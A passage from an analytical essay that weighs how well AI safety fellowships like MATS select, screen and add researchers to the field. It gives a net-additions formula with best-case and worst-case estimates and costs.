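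The objection also assumes that selectors can recognise exceptional people in advance. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* includes one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior people who already cared about AI safety when they met. The researcher rated, on a ten-point scale, how promising each person had seemed at the first meeting and how promising they seemed now. The average rating rose by only 0.05 points, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, which is large when most ratings lay between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

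Two people is a very small sample, and a selector learns less from a single meeting than from a full application. The researcher also reconstructed the first ratings from memory. Knowing how someone turned out tends to distort such memories, so the original impressions may have been even less accurate than they appear.

MATS has better data. Its applications predicted mentors' later ratings only weakly, and MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) calls fine distinctions within the top fifth "largely guesswork". MATS also found that a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. The test may still be useful, because people admitted with poor coding scores probably had other strengths, which would hide a link between coding and performance among those admitted.

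Some evidence suggests that selectors do better than this. In the Dutch grant competitions, higher-ranked applicants went on to publish more and receive more citations. Those applicants already had doctorates, so selectors had more of a record to judge. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* likewise finds that reviewers' scores for past publications were the most consistent predictor of later ratings and publications. Selectors may therefore identify strong senior researchers more reliably than strong beginners.

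The person who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good and similar bootcamps could not recall anyone admitted from the bottom tenth of the ratings who turned out to be in the top tenth. This is weaker evidence for the ratings than it sounds, because even if they had no predictive value, each person from the bottom tenth would have only a 10% chance of finishing in the top tenth. Among 15 such people, there would be about a one in five chance that none of them would do so.

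Selection can probably separate weak applicants from good ones, but not reliably pick the best of the good ones. If so, some future stars are near the cut-off, and a near-miss study would include them. This only partly answers the objection, because a study of 90 people on each side of the cut-off might contain two or three stars in total. It could estimate how many people entered the field, but its estimate of the value of their work would depend mostly on which side those two or three happened to be on.

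### Screening candidates for employers

A fellowship can also help employers without adding anyone to the field. In MATS's interviews, employers gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a recommendation from someone they trusted. A fellowship gives them months of evidence about how a person works. Anthropic's own fellowship, which has had more than 200 people since early 2025, lets its researchers observe possible recruits directly.

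Suppose all 80 alumni working in the field would have entered it anyway, but employers hired each of them a month sooner because a mentor could vouch for them. The program would have added no one to the field, but the field would have gained nearly seven years of work. Better matches between people and jobs could be worth even more. Researchers could measure both effects by asking employers how long each search took and how well the person did, then comparing alumni with other hires.

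A program designed to screen candidates might look different from one designed to recruit them. Some employers wanted four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Others thought even three months was too short to tell whether someone could work independently.

Screening can also do harm if employers come to rely on it. Fellowships mostly select for research skills, and Żurek reports that people who want to work in operations or management struggle to get a first job without having done a fellowship. Screening then moves jobs towards people who attended a fellowship, even if others would do them better. Any list of known candidates will also miss people. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), roughly half of the people eventually hired for jobs its headhunters worked on had never been in its database.

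### From 40 net additions to 2.5

The net-additions formula shows how much the uncertainty about jobs and commitment matters. Take a program with 100 fellows, 80 of whom later work in AI safety. Suppose 40% would have entered the field anyway and none displaced anyone:

**100 × (0.8 − 0.4) × (1 − 0) = 40**

Now suppose 70% would have entered anyway and three quarters of the additional entrants displaced someone equally suitable:

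**100 × (0.8 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.75) = 2.5**

All these inputs are assumptions. The 80% matches Clay's rough estimate. The 40% is close to the 37% of participants in one MATS round who expected to be doing alignment research that winter without the program. The 70% might suit a program that picks committed people who could easily join another program. The British guide suggests three quarters for high displacement.

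| | None displaced others | Three quarters displaced others |
|---|---|---|
| 40% would have entered anyway | 40 | 10 |
| 70% would have entered anyway | 10 | 2.5 |

With the same placement rate, a program could therefore add sixteen times as many people to the field in the best case as in the worst. At the MATS rate for autumn 2026, stipends for 100 fellows cost about $1.15 million, or roughly $29,000 per net addition in the best case and $460,000 in the worst. These figures exclude housing, staff and computing.

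A near-miss study could estimate how many people would have entered anyway, which would narrow the range to 10–40 or to 2.5–10. To narrow it further, researchers would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead. They would have to repeat the question over time, because the answer depends on how many posts are open and could change within a year if donations let organisations expand.
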